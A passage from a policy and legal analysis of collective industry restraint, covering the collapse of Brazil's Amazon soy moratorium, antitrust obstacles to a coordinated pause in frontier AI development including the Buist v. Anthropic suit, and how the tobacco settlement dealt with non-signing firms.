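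### Where else the clearing could have gone

The most serious objection is displacement. If traders will not buy soy grown on cleared rainforest, growers can clear savanna instead, and plenty of it remained in the Cerrado. Gibbs and colleagues found that between 11 and 23 percent of each year's soy expansion there from 2007 to 2013 replaced native vegetation. In the newest farming frontier, in the eastern Cerrado, the share over the whole period was nearly 40 percent.

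Those numbers show that the ban left a great deal of habitat unprotected, but not that it drove farmers across the boundary. Heilmayr and colleagues tested for this by comparing soy land in the Cerrado close to the Amazon with soy land further away. If growers were moving into the Cerrado, the closer land should have lost more of its vegetation, but it did not. The researchers could not rule out more distant effects, such as extra clearing in another country to meet the same demand, so they made no claim about deforestation worldwide.

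The moratorium also applied to individual fields rather than whole farms, so a grower could clear forest for another purpose, such as cattle, and still sell soy from an older field. In Mato Grosso, the state that grows most of the Amazon's soy, Gibbs and colleagues counted at least 627 soy farms that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium. Traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the ban. This loophole left a lot of forest unprotected, but Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant rise in clearing for other uses on soy farms, compared with similar farms in the Cerrado. The growers who cleared land for cattle would probably have done so anyway.

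The traders gave up very little soy under the moratorium, so G, the gain from defecting, was small, which helps to explain why the moratorium lasted. Gibbs and colleagues estimated that the Amazon had enough suitable land, already cleared and eligible under the ban, to hold more than six times the soy area of 2014. Soy production there rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School. Most of the loss fell on farmers who owned forest they could legally clear, and they had no vote in the arrangement.

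### A state makes restraint expensive

Farmers objected that private companies were overriding national law. A grower who cleared the permitted 20 percent had broken no law but still could not sell to the main buyers. Aprosoja, the soy farmers' association, called the pact inequitable and undemocratic in 2019, and members of President Bolsonaro's government joined in the criticism. Environmentalists can reply that buyers are free to choose their suppliers, which is a strong argument for one buyer acting alone but a weaker one when the buyers of 90 percent of a crop make the same choice together.

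The farmers won in Mato Grosso, where a 2024 state law withdrew tax incentives and grants of public land from companies that joined agreements like the moratorium. Rondônia passed a similar law. Left-wing parties challenged the laws in Brazil's Supreme Court (STF). Justice Flávio Dino suspended the Mato Grosso law, then restored its tax clause from 1 January 2026. According to a colleague's summary in the STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025), he reasoned that a state need not grant new benefits to companies that demand more than the law requires.

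Separately, in August 2025, investigators at the competition authority, CADE, opened a case against the two associations and about 30 traders and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. They suspected a buyers' cartel and objected that the working group let competitors share commercial information. But the pact had worked because nearly all the buyers had joined and each could check the others, the same features that drew these objections. American and European law raises similar difficulties for agreements between competitors to hold back. CADE's tribunal postponed the order until January 2026, and in November 2025 Dino's decision in the STF's *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025) suspended every court and administrative case on the moratorium.

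So at the start of the new year, the competition order was suspended but the tax clause was not. The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025) had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that some of the largest traders would leave to protect their tax benefits. The Brazilian Association of Vegetable Oil Industries (ABIOVE), one of the two associations that had founded the pact, announced its withdrawal in the first days of January. ADM, Bunge and Cargill, the companies Greenpeace had named 20 years earlier, were among those that left. Country Guide's *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* reports that Aprosoja's Mato Grosso branch called the withdrawals a victory, while Greenpeace said the traders were breaking promises to investors and international markets.

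Machado da Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões*, put the traders' tax benefits at 4.7 billion reais, very roughly $900 million. A trader leaves a public pact openly, so p is 1. With no fine to pay, it will stay only while L is greater than G. For almost 20 years, the goodwill of foreign customers was worth more to the traders than a little extra soy. Mato Grosso then added the tax benefits to G, which made G greater than L for most of the large traders at once. Fear of a later cartel fine may have made the decision easier, but the timing suggests the tax clause decided it. A government that wanted AI companies to move faster could use the same method without banning any agreement between them.

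A contract like the Bangladesh Accord would have made it harder for a trader to drop its obligations before the term ended if they became costly. The soy traders could leave the moratorium without giving notice or paying compensation. Still, a contract might not have saved the moratorium, because a large enough tax penalty would have given the traders a reason to let the contract expire.

### The ruling of August 2026

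On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both the moratorium and the state laws against it. A majority of the justices held that the pact was constitutional, while three would have left its validity to CADE (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). The court ordered an end to the pending cases, including those at CADE, where opponents had sought compensation and a ruling against the pact. It also allowed Mato Grosso and Rondônia to continue denying benefits to participants.

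*STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026) reports that Dino called this a balance in which companies may buy soy from whomever they like and states may decide whom to subsidise. Edson Fachin, the court's president, dissented on the second point and argued that a state should not use its tax system to penalise companies for protecting the environment. The majority required only that states wait before ending a benefit, either until the following year or for 90 days, depending on the benefit.

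The traders could now revive the moratorium without fear of the old cartel case, but they have shown little sign of wanting to, and they would lose benefits if they did. ABIOVE welcomed the legal certainty and, as Sá Pessoa noted, referred to the pact in the past tense. Aprosoja's Mato Grosso branch promised to fight any successor. At the end of November, Garattoni's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

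### Deforestation since the traders left

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, estimated that deforestation in the Legal Amazon, the administrative region that contains the forest, fell to 3,335 square kilometres between August 2025 and July 2026. That was 41.8 percent less than the year before and the lowest figure on record, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026). Deforestation in the Cerrado fell by 23.8 percent, also to a record low, according to INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica*.

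Mato Grosso is the state to watch, and its figures so far show no immediate surge in deforestation after the withdrawal. In the year to July 2025, with the moratorium still in force, it was the only Amazon state where deforestation rose, by 26.7 percent, according to Só Notícias' *Monitoramento anual mostra que Mato Grosso foi o único da Amazônia* (2026). In the following year, which includes the first seven months after the withdrawal, the area under satellite alerts there fell by 49 percent, according to NovoEste's *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026).

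That year's deforestation count is too early a test of whether the moratorium still mattered. Five months of the year came before the traders left, and farmers need time to clear forest and prepare it for soy. They also have easier land to use first, the pasture that ranchers cleared after 2008 and that the moratorium had kept free of soy. Planting there now adds nothing to the deforestation count. Pressure on standing forest may come later, once that pasture runs short or ranchers clear forest to replace it.

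A study published in *Science* in July 2026 projected that the end of the pact would lead to the clearing of up to 1.4 million additional hectares of forest by 2035, an increase of 17 percent, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fim da Moratória da Soja aumentará desmate da amazônia em 17%* (2026). Those figures imply that about 8,000 square kilometres a year would be cleared even with the moratorium in place, more than twice the latest annual total. The extra loss could be much smaller than projected if federal enforcement keeps clearing near its present level, but a change of government could easily push it up. The share of new soy planted on former forest, which Gibbs and colleagues measured, would be a better test than total deforestation, but it will take several more harvests to show a trend.

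## When competition law forbids an agreement to slow down

Brazil's competition authority suspected the soy traders of running a buyers' cartel, and an American court could take a similar view of AI companies that promise each other to pause. Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, has prohibited every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints.

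Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The judge or jury looks at the market, asks whether the agreement harms competition, and weighs any harm against competitive benefits such as a better product. These cases take years and require economic evidence, and defendants usually win them. A few kinds are illegal per se, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, the defendants cannot argue that the agreement did no harm or that they had a good reason for it.

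The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and injured customers can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss, and a court can make any one defendant pay the whole sum. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison, but it mostly reserves them for price-fixing and similar schemes.

Illegality would also make a pause contract very hard to enforce. The Supreme Court explained in *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959) that courts will not enforce a promise if doing so would carry out the restraint that the Sherman Act forbids. So if one AI company resumed training early and its rivals sued for the agreed penalty, the company could argue that the contract was illegal. If the court agreed, the penalty F would in effect be zero, whatever amount the contract specified.

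### The case against a pause contract

The argument that a pause contract is illegal has four steps.

1. Frontier developers are competitors, and a contract to pause is an agreement between them.
2. A promise not to train or release models limits output.
3. Courts treat limits on output agreed between competitors as illegal per se.
4. Even under the rule of reason, a court would count only benefits to competition, and greater safety is not one of them.

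The first step, proving an agreement, is hard to dispute when there is a signed contract. It fails if each company decides for itself, because parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied this reasoning to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. He saw little antitrust risk in voluntary pausing and considerable risk in a direct contract. The risk with a shared auditor falls in between, because each company contracts only with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Complying with a legal duty to pause would not violate antitrust law.

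The safest design under antitrust law is therefore a statute. The safest one that companies can adopt without a government is the voluntary version, which does the least to hold anyone to a pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that a plaintiff would use the same features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties, to prove the agreement and its terms.

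A company might dispute the second step by arguing that a training run is not a product. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because an agreement between competitors to delay a better model harms customers, and courts protect competition in quality and innovation as well as in price.

The third step is more open to challenge. It rests on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged the television rules of the NCAA, which governs college sport. The rules limited how many football games its members could sell to broadcasters and how often any one team could appear. The Supreme Court said that agreements between competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. But it applied the rule of reason to the NCAA, because college teams cannot offer a competition at all unless they agree on some rules. The NCAA still lost, because its plan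 raised prices and cut the number of games on television, and the sport did not need it.

The reasoning about sport fits AI companies badly, because they do not need one another's agreement to build a model. Their better argument is that courts are reluctant to apply the per se rule to arrangements they know little about, and judges have no experience of a pause triggered by a failed safety test. Felstead thought that an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.

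If the companies won that point, they would face the fourth step, which is the hardest. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", without considering whether the claim was true. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so any argument that competition was too dangerous should be made to Congress.

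The more promising way to distinguish an AI pause from the engineers' ban is by scope. The ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones, whereas a pause could apply to one dangerous capability and end once the model passed its test. Felstead saw some merit in a different argument, that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any sale. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge are not parties to the engineer's contract either, and that did not help the engineers' case.

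A contract to stop all frontier training for six months would probably be illegal. A narrow pause run by an independent tester has a fair chance of being upheld under the rule of reason, particularly if the companies can show that it benefits competition because customers would not buy untested models. They might have to defend the pause in court for several years before they know whether it is legal.

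### Carmakers and smog

In January 1969, days before President Johnson left office, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. By then scientists had known for more than a decade that car exhaust caused much of the smog in Los Angeles. The carmakers had responded by signing an agreement in 1955 that let each use the others' patents on pollution equipment without paying royalties.

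The government alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete on pollution control, in addition to sharing clean technology for free. Under the alleged agreement, no company would announce or fit a device before the others were ready, and they would coordinate what they offered outside inventors for patents. This would have removed most of the reason to develop devices quickly, even though free sharing sounds public-spirited. A company that invented a better device would have had to give it to its rivals and then wait for them to install it.

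The government cited events in California in 1964. The carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although the government said they could have done so a year earlier. That June, California approved four devices made by companies outside the car industry, which under state law made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. By the end of the summer, the carmakers had announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. If the government was right, the alleged agreement to hold back exhaust controls lasted only until outside companies could sell them.

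The government and the carmakers settled the case that autumn, before trial, with a consent decree that included no fine and no admission of guilt. The carmakers had to end the patent agreement and license the patents it covered to anyone who asked. The decree also prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, and restricted the technical information they could exchange and the joint statements they could make to regulators about emission standards.

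New York City and other public bodies had objected to the settlement because a judgment after a trial would have helped them claim damages. Those who sued anyway got little from the courts. A federal appeals court held that farmers could not recover damages under antitrust law for crops harmed by smog, and in 1976 it upheld a lower court's refusal to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars.

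A jury would notice that the carmakers allegedly delayed a remedy, whereas AI companies would be delaying a hazard. Whether a judge would let the jury consider that difference depends on the third and fourth steps of the argument. The 1969 case sets no precedent on those steps, because no court ever decided whether the carmakers' agreement was illegal.

### German carmakers and the smaller tank

Europe's decision came much later and is a more useful precedent because the European Commission made formal findings. Many modern diesel cars spray a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go further between refills, but it takes up more room.

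Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. They agreed on tank sizes, refill ranges and a common estimate of how much AdBlue a car would use. They also exchanged sensitive information about their plans. Each company could therefore be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

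On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined the companies €875 million, about €502 million for Volkswagen and €373 million for BMW. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The decision did not concern the software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price-fixing or sharing of markets, and it cut the fines by 20 percent because the theory was new.

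This is uncomfortably close to pacing. The carmakers broke competition law by agreeing how much better their products would get, even though they had not agreed to stop selling anything. The treatment of Daimler is also a problem for companies that agree to slow down without legal cover. The US Justice Department has a similar leniency policy for criminal cartels, so a member that wants to leave a pause may be able to protect itself by reporting the others.

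The Commission also told the carmakers that they had been free to standardize the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop the software that controls the dose. The equivalent for AI companies would be shared tests and reporting formats, without a shared limit on capability.

European law is more flexible than American law in that it can exempt an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings enough benefit, passes a fair share of it to consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption for washing machine makers that had agreed to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted the savings on electricity bills and also the environmental benefits to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the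 more efficient machines. The decision is a precedent for approving an agreement between competitors to give up a harmful product, but nobody has tried to use the exemption for a pause in AI development.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called on the industry to pace itself. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

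Cartel cases usually rely on secret emails or an insider's confession, but the plaintiffs here have neither. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that every factual source in their complaint is an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind some weeks earlier. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs also allege a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July.

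Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The first argument is unfair, because a company that asks whether a plan is lawful has not admitted that it isn't. The second is stronger, though much depends on what the companies went ahead with.

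The theory of harm is also unusual. The subscribers argue that they pay for access to the best models and a stream of improvements, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. They do not allege that prices rose. Suppose a $20 subscription would have been worth $22 without the agreement. The loss is $2 a month, which the court would triple to $6. For 20 million subscribers over a year, that comes to $1.44 billion, which these companies could afford. The injunction that the plaintiffs also want is a greater threat, because it could stop the companies from coordinating a slowdown at all.

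The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected any product yet, which makes damages hard to prove. They may have more trouble showing that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct. The rivals had said publicly that AI should advance more slowly, but they had named no rate or date, and none had committed to holding back a particular model. Lehane's remark could be more damaging. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and notes of a meeting about release dates or capability limits would be much better evidence than a social media post.

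By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies. None had responded, and no judge had certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The first case conference is set for 23 December.

### Who should get an exemption

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He was responding to regulation in general rather than to the waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate.

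Two weeks after the essay, Trump signed the White House accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord is a weak defence in an antitrust case, though it may look like permission. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for getting approval and the companies had not followed it.

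Critics suspect that the companies want an exemption for their own benefit. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because slower progress would save the leading developers a great deal of money on computing and could preserve their lead if they wrote the rules.

Companies have misused safety rules before. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote no. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel companies, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the company could not claim antitrust immunity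 on the grounds that this was lobbying.

Still, the risk may be real even if the companies' motive is selfish, and Stan notes that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That distinction is sensible and matches the law, which lets competitors lobby together even for a rule that would restrict competition. The companies may jointly ask for a compulsory pause, but the right to lobby would not protect an agreement to pause while they waited for an answer.

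Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and noted the long history of anticompetitive standards adopted in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected that agencies lack the expertise, and perhaps the legal power, to weigh safety against lost competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the answers can't be taken to represent the profession. If the engineers' case does rule out weighing safety against competition, agency guidance cannot make a true pause contract lawful, and only legislation can.

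### Lawful ways to slow down together

The lawful routes differ mainly in whom they protect the companies from. For example, a letter from the Justice Department does not protect them from a lawsuit by a subscriber.

| Route | Who must act | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private suits | Binds non-signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute ordering a pause | Congress and the president | Full | Full | Yes |
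| Amended research law | Congress and the president | Partial | Partial | No |
| Section 708 agreement | The president or a delegate, and the attorney general | A defence | A defence | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Strong in practice, but only from the department | None | No |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Some | None | No |

A company that pauses to comply with a statute has not conspired with anyone, but the statute protects only the pause it requires. If Congress ordered a three-month pause and the companies agreed among themselves to make it six, the extra three months would rest on an ordinary agreement between competitors. A state could also displace competition within its borders if it states the policy clearly and supervises the companies itself.

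A less drastic statute would leave the pause voluntary and reduce the legal risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, as a pause does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) proposes that Congress amend the act to allow restrictions linked to a specific safety trigger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. It also suggests an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, modelled on a 2015 law on cyber threats. That exemption would let companies warn each other about a failed test, but not agree to stop work because of it.

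Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a **business review letter**, which says whether the department would sue. They have to ask before they start, because the letter covers only proposed conduct. It states the department's present intentions, which can change, but the department has never brought a criminal case against a company that fully disclosed its plan and received a favourable letter. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. A letter would suit an agreement to share test results or hire a common auditor, where the law is favourable and the companies mainly need reassurance.

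**New agency guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, dissented from the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The old ones had "safety zones" for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market, or with at least three comparable independent research efforts outside them. Felstead doubted that these limits would help frontier developers, who are too few and too large. The zones also did not cover per se illegal agreements. New guidelines could state that the agencies will judge a pause triggered by a safety test under the rule of reason. A court hearing a private suit might find the guidelines persuasive but would not have to follow them.

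**Section 708 of the Defense Production Act**, a law from the Korean War, allows competitors to cooperate under government supervision when conditions may threaten the national defence. The government sponsors the agreement, publishes notice of the meetings where companies draft it, and keeps a record of them. The attorney general must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. A company that follows the approved terms has a defence against federal and private antitrust suits, and against claims that it broke other contracts by complying. The agreement can last up to five years, and the government can renew it.

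Officials have used section 708 to organise shipping for the military and, from August 2020, to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Those agreements were meant to get goods where the government needed them, and nobody has tested whether section 708 can support an agreement to make less of something. The Act defines national defence to include the protection of critical infrastructure, so a pause on models that can break into power grids might qualify. A general slowdown to give safety researchers more time would be harder to justify.

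Section 708 is probably the best route for American companies that want to pause before Congress acts. It needs no new legislation, and it protects them from legal action by customers as well as by the government. But participation is voluntary, so a company could decline to join and keep training. The companies would also need approval from an administration that wants American AI to move faster.

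## How tobacco and banking dealt with firms that did not sign

A restraint usually costs its signers money, and some of that money goes to companies that never signed. If four firms raise their prices to pay for a promise, a fifth that made no promise can undercut them and still earn more on each sale than it did before. The stricter the restraint, the more a company gains by staying out and the more reason each signer has to leave. Under the Bangladesh Accord and the soy moratorium, the only remedy was to recruit as many companies as possible. American cigarette makers and the world's largest banks found ways to reach outsiders, but both needed governments to do it.

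### What the cigarette makers gave up

In the Master Settlement Agreement of 23 November 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories settled with the four largest cigarette makers: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The states wanted to recover what they had spent on treating smokers, and in the settlement they gave up their past and future claims for those costs. The other four states had already settled separately.

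In return, the companies agreed to stop using cartoons and billboards in their marketing, putting brand names on clothing and aiming advertising at the young. They also agreed to pay the states every year, forever. The payments rise by at least 3 percent a year for inflation and fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case*, which is critical of the settlement, puts the total payments at $206 billion and the added cost at about 35 cents a pack.

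More than 50 smaller companies joined later. Those that signed in the first few months got a better deal, because they owed nothing on sales up to roughly their existing market share.

### Making outsiders pay

A company outside the settlement could undersell the signers by about those 35 cents. In response, all the states enacted a model law attached to the settlement. It required a cigarette maker selling in a state to join the settlement or put a fixed sum per cigarette into escrow, an account that the company owned but could not draw on. If the state sues the company over the costs of smoking and wins or settles, it collects from the account. Otherwise the company gets its deposit back after 25 years. The Arbitration Panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023), an award by three former federal judges in a later dispute over payments, describes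 these terms. The law was meant to stop a company from taking quick profits and having nothing left by the time a state sued.

A non-signer's deposit costs it less than a signer's payment of the same amount. Suppose a non-signer could earn 10 percent a year on its capital but instead deposits $1 million in an account that pays 4 percent. The interest and the eventual refund are worth about $455,000 today, so the deposit costs the company about $545,000, while a signer that owes $1 million loses the full amount. But the signer also gets protection from the states' lawsuits, which the non-signer does not. The panel called the two burdens similar but not necessarily identical.

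The escrow requirement did not restrict marketing, so a non-signer that made its deposits could still market cigarettes in ways the signers had given up. Federal law extended several of the limits, including the ban on branded clothing, to the whole industry only in 2009 and 2010.

States also had to collect the deposits, but a state has little to gain by pursuing small cigarette companies for money it may have to return. The settlement therefore put the states' income at risk. If the signers lose enough of the market to outsiders, their payments to the states fall, but a state that "diligently enforced" its escrow law keeps its full share. A committee of the North Dakota Legislature (1999) heard in January 1999 that the payment to a state without the law "could go down to zero".

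### The adjustment for 2003

The first year the parties disputed was 2003. A New York judge set out the market shares in a ruling on how to read the clause (Ramos 2006, *State of New York v Morris*). The dollar figures come from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which advises the states on the settlement.

1. The signers had 99.58 percent of the market in 1997, the last full year before the settlement, and 91.63 percent in 2003. They had lost 7.95 percentage points.
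2. The contract ignores the first 2 points, which leaves 5.95.
3. It cuts the payments by 3 percent for each remaining point. On unrounded figures, the cut is 17.83 percent.
4. Payments for the year were a little over $6.4 billion, so the cut comes to $1.148 billion, as NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023) shows.

A state that neglects its escrow law loses more when more of the other states enforce theirs. For example, a state entitled to 2 percent of the money would receive about $129 million before any cut. If no state enforced its law, each would lose 17.83 percent, which is $23 million for this state. If states with half the total entitlement prove that they were diligent, their part of the cut moves to the others, and this state's loss doubles to $46 million. If the states that failed to enforce are entitled to only a tenth of the money,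 their combined cut is $1.148 billion, but their payments total only $643 million. They lose all of those payments, including this state's $129 million, and the companies cannot recover the rest of the cut.

The cut also required independent economists to find that the settlement was "a significant factor" in the signers' loss of market share. The Brattle Group, which the parties hired, attributed only 3 to 3.5 of the 7.95 percentage points lost to the settlement, so the signers would probably have lost more than half of that share anyway. New York argued that the economists should also ignore the first 2 points of the loss that the settlement had caused. Ramos agreed, which left 1 to 1.5 points attributable to the settlement out of a loss of 5.95. Two weeks later, the economists still concluded in their final decision that the settlement had contributed significantly, according to the Pew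 Charitable Trusts' *State Attorneys Generals to Guard Tobacco Funds* (2006).

### A refund that emptied the accounts

By then the states had discovered a loophole in their model law. Under Maryland's original version, for example, a non-signer could reclaim any part of its deposit that exceeded the state's share of what the company would have paid nationally as a signer.

The refund is harmless if a company sells everywhere, but it lets a small manufacturer avoid nearly the whole burden by concentrating on a few states. Suppose a company sells 10 million packs, all in a state entitled to 2 percent of the settlement money, and deposits 35 cents on each, or $3.5 million. As a signer, it would have owed about the same amount nationally, and this state would have received 2 percent of that, or $70,000. The company could therefore take back $3.43 million immediately. Most states repealed the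 refund within a few years, though Missouri kept it for much longer.

The arbitration panel described other flaws. A company could sell for up to 15 months before its first deposit was due, then stop selling in that state and start again in another. A court could not ban it from selling until it had knowingly broken the law twice. Suing was slow, and states sometimes had trouble identifying whom to sue. States therefore passed further laws that let them ban the sale of a defaulting company's cigarettes. Wisconsin, for example, tracked each non-signer's sales and deposits and prohibited sales by any company that failed to pay, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Wisconsin to Receive $24 Million After Arbitration Win*.

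By the settlement's measure, non-signers had 0.4 percent of the market in 1997, 8.4 percent in 2003 and 5.7 percent in 2007. Much of the fall after 2003 depends on the number of cigarettes assumed to come from an ounce of loose tobacco. NAAG also publishes the shares using the escrow laws' assumption, which counts fewer cigarettes per ounce. By that measure, non-signers had 5.9 percent in 2003, 6.2 percent in 2004 and 5.4 percent in 2007. The repairs to the law probably stopped the rise without reversing much of it.

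The measures against non-signers did not permanently stop them from gaining market share. Their share, as the tobacco settlement calculates it, stayed below 7 percent until 2017, then rose to 10.2 percent in 2021 and was 9.8 percent in 2022. The signers' payments to the states for 2024 could have been cut by at most $1.69 billion, according to NAAG's 2025 table of maximum adjustments.

The market share of the tobacco settlement's original signers fell from 93.6 percent in 1999 to 76.5 percent in 2022. About two-thirds of that loss went to companies that joined the settlement later, and the rest went to non-signers. If non-signers had been free to undersell the signers, fewer of the later joiners would have had a reason to join or to stay.

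### Arguments over "diligent"

The settlement does not define diligent enforcement. Panels of three former federal judges decide disputes over payments, and the companies have contested the states' diligence year after year. Fifteen states arbitrated over 2003 sales, and the panel ruled on 11 September 2013. The Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules in Favor of New York State* (2013) reports that New York won, and its *Arbitration Panel Rules Against State of New Mexico* (2013) reports that New Mexico lost part of its payment. The award covering Maryland's enforcement from 2005 to 2007 came in November 2023.

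These delays favour the companies, which can withhold the disputed money while the disputes continue. The Tobacco Law Blog reports that Iowa eventually settled, complaining that it and eight other states were still fighting over payments from more than 18 years earlier and had received none of the disputed money. New York had already settled despite its victory, and the settlement released $550 million from a disputed account, according to CSP Daily News' *New York, Tobacco Cos. Settle MSA Disputes*. According to Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal*, Washington state agreed in April 2025 to take $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and other makers, and later about $66 million from Philip Morris, but its arbitration covering the years after 2015 continues.

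Still, the threat gave the states a strong reason to enforce. Wisconsin recovered $24 million by proving that it had done so from 2005 to 2007. Defining diligence, for example as collecting a minimum share of deposits, would have kept that incentive and avoided much of the litigation.

### Why the antitrust suits failed

The tobacco settlement looks much like a cartel. The largest companies in the industry signed one contract, prices rose, and state laws then raised costs for anyone who tried to undercut them. Each signer's payments also rise with its market share, so a signer that cuts its price to win customers must pay out part of what it gains. Wholesalers, importers, smokers and non-signers all sued.

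Antitrust challenges to the tobacco settlement and its related escrow laws failed in more than 20 cases between 1999 and 2012, according to NAAG's *MSA Antitrust Precedents*, which lists only cases that the states won. Courts gave two main reasons. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a wholesaler had described a plausible antitrust violation, but held that the tobacco companies were immune because the rule that lets competitors lobby the government together also covered their settlement with the states. Other courts examined the escrow laws and found that requiring a company to make deposits does not require it to agree on prices with anybody.

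The challengers came closest to winning in New York, where an appeals court let cigarette importers proceed with their claim in *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* in 2004. The importers lost at trial, and the same court upheld that result in 2010. The four companies would almost certainly have been liable if they had agreed to raise prices and limit advertising without the states' involvement.

### A two-day pause among banks

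Banks faced a different version of the outsider problem, and the restraint they agreed to was a very short pause. It concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. If one party to such a contract becomes insolvent, the other can normally cancel it and sell the collateral. This is sensible protection for each party, but when hundreds do it to the same bank on the same day, they may force it to sell assets for whatever price it can get, which lowers the value of everyone else's assets and can bring down other banks.

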